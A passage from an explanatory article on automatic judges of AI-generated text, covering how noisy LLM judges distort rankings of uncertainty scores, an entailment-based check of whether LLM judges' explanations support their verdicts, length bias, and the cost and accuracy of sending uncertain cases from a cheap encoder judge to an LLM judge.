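A year later, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Sixty-one used automatic judges, but only 14 of those had checked the judge against human verdicts. Twenty-six papers used LLM judges, the most common kind, and 19 used word overlap.

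Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven uncertainty scores on four models' answers to factual questions, once with human verdicts and once with automatic ones. Poor judges often hurt the best scores most. For one Llama model on ambiguous questions, the best score had an AUC of 0.79 with human verdicts. With judges whose F1 was below 0.3, its AUC fell by 0.37 on average, and its rank fell from first to an average of 6.4. For a Qwen model on TriviaQA, judges below the same F1 threshold moved the worst score from seventh place to an average rank of 1.3.

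The two error categories in their title are failing a right answer and passing a wrong one. A good uncertainty score assigns high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, so both errors by the judge count against it. A worthless score is as likely to gain from such errors as to lose.

The net effect depends on which answers each kind of error affects, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Even judges with F1 between about 0.8 and 0.9 differed in how well they reproduced the human ranking of uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend comparing both a judge's verdicts and the resulting ranking with those from people. Some of the changes in rank are probably noise, because each test had only about 100 answers and usually one annotator, although resampling the questions gave similar patterns.

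### An entailment model that checks LLM judges

Small encoders can also help evaluate LLM judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge's explanation supports its verdict. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with human preferences and the reasons for them. Twelve LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose between the responses and explained their choices. An entailment model then inferred which response each explanation favoured, from the explanation alone.

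The researchers first tried the entailment model on explanations written by people. It recovered the writer's preference 81% to 88% of the time in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba, so they excluded Yoruba from this analysis. When an LLM judge's verdict disagreed with people's, about 66% of the judge's explanations still supported the verdict, according to the entailment model. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

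People also read 390 of the judges' explanations and agreed with the entailment model on 72%. Where the judge's verdict was wrong, they found that verdict in 87% of the explanations and the correct one in 2%, while the entailment model found them in 70% and 14%. The model's errors made the judges look less consistent than they were, so correcting those errors strengthens the main finding.

Ten of the twelve LLM judges also chose the longer response more often than people did, so replacing an encoder with an LLM judge won't necessarily remove length bias on open-ended answers.

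### When a cheap first pass saves money

The encoder of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues takes about 200 milliseconds to grade an answer on an Apple M1 laptop. At that speed, one laptop can grade 1,000 answers in a little over three minutes and a million in about 56 hours. Training the encoder took about 20 hours of GPU time, not counting the work of producing a million labelled examples.

A common way to save money is to let the cheap judge decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to an LLM judge. With c for the cheap judge's cost per answer, C for the LLM judge's cost and u for the share sent on, the average cost is c + u·C. This is less than using the LLM judge for everything if:

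u < 1 − c/C

Do Rosario and Atef give prices of $0.05 per thousand claims checked with Jev and $8.93 per thousand with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, using Jev as a first pass saves money unless it sends more than 99.4% of claims on to GPT-6 Astra. If the LLM judge cost $0.10 per thousand, the limit would be 50%.

Setting up the first pass also costs money, mainly for the human labels needed to choose the cutoffs. If the cheap judge passes 20% of cases to the LLM judge, the combined cost at the first set of prices is $1.84 per thousand cases, which is $7.09 less than using the LLM judge for all of them. A developer who spends $500 on labels recovers it after about 70,500 cases. Someone who grades 5,000 answers once would do better to use only the LLM judge.

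The accuracy of the combined system depends on how many of the cheap judge's mistakes are among the cases it passes to the LLM judge. Suppose the cheap judge makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts and passes on the 2,000 cases with the least certain scores, and the LLM judge gets 90% of those right. If 600 of the mistakes were among those cases, 400 remain and the LLM judge adds 200, so accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the mistakes were spread evenly, 800 remain and the LLM judge adds 200, so accuracy stays at 90% even though the developer has paid for 2,000 LLM verdicts.

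Some of the worst mistakes get confident scores. In the software filter that Frias audited, every harmful edit had a cosine above 0.83, so escalating only edits that scored between 0.35 and 0.65 would have caught none of them. The encoder of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also gives most answers scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few uncertain cases to escalate.

A developer can also send the LLM judge a random sample of the clear cases to look for confident mistakes. At Astra's price, checking 2% of the clear cases would add about 14 cents per thousand cases.
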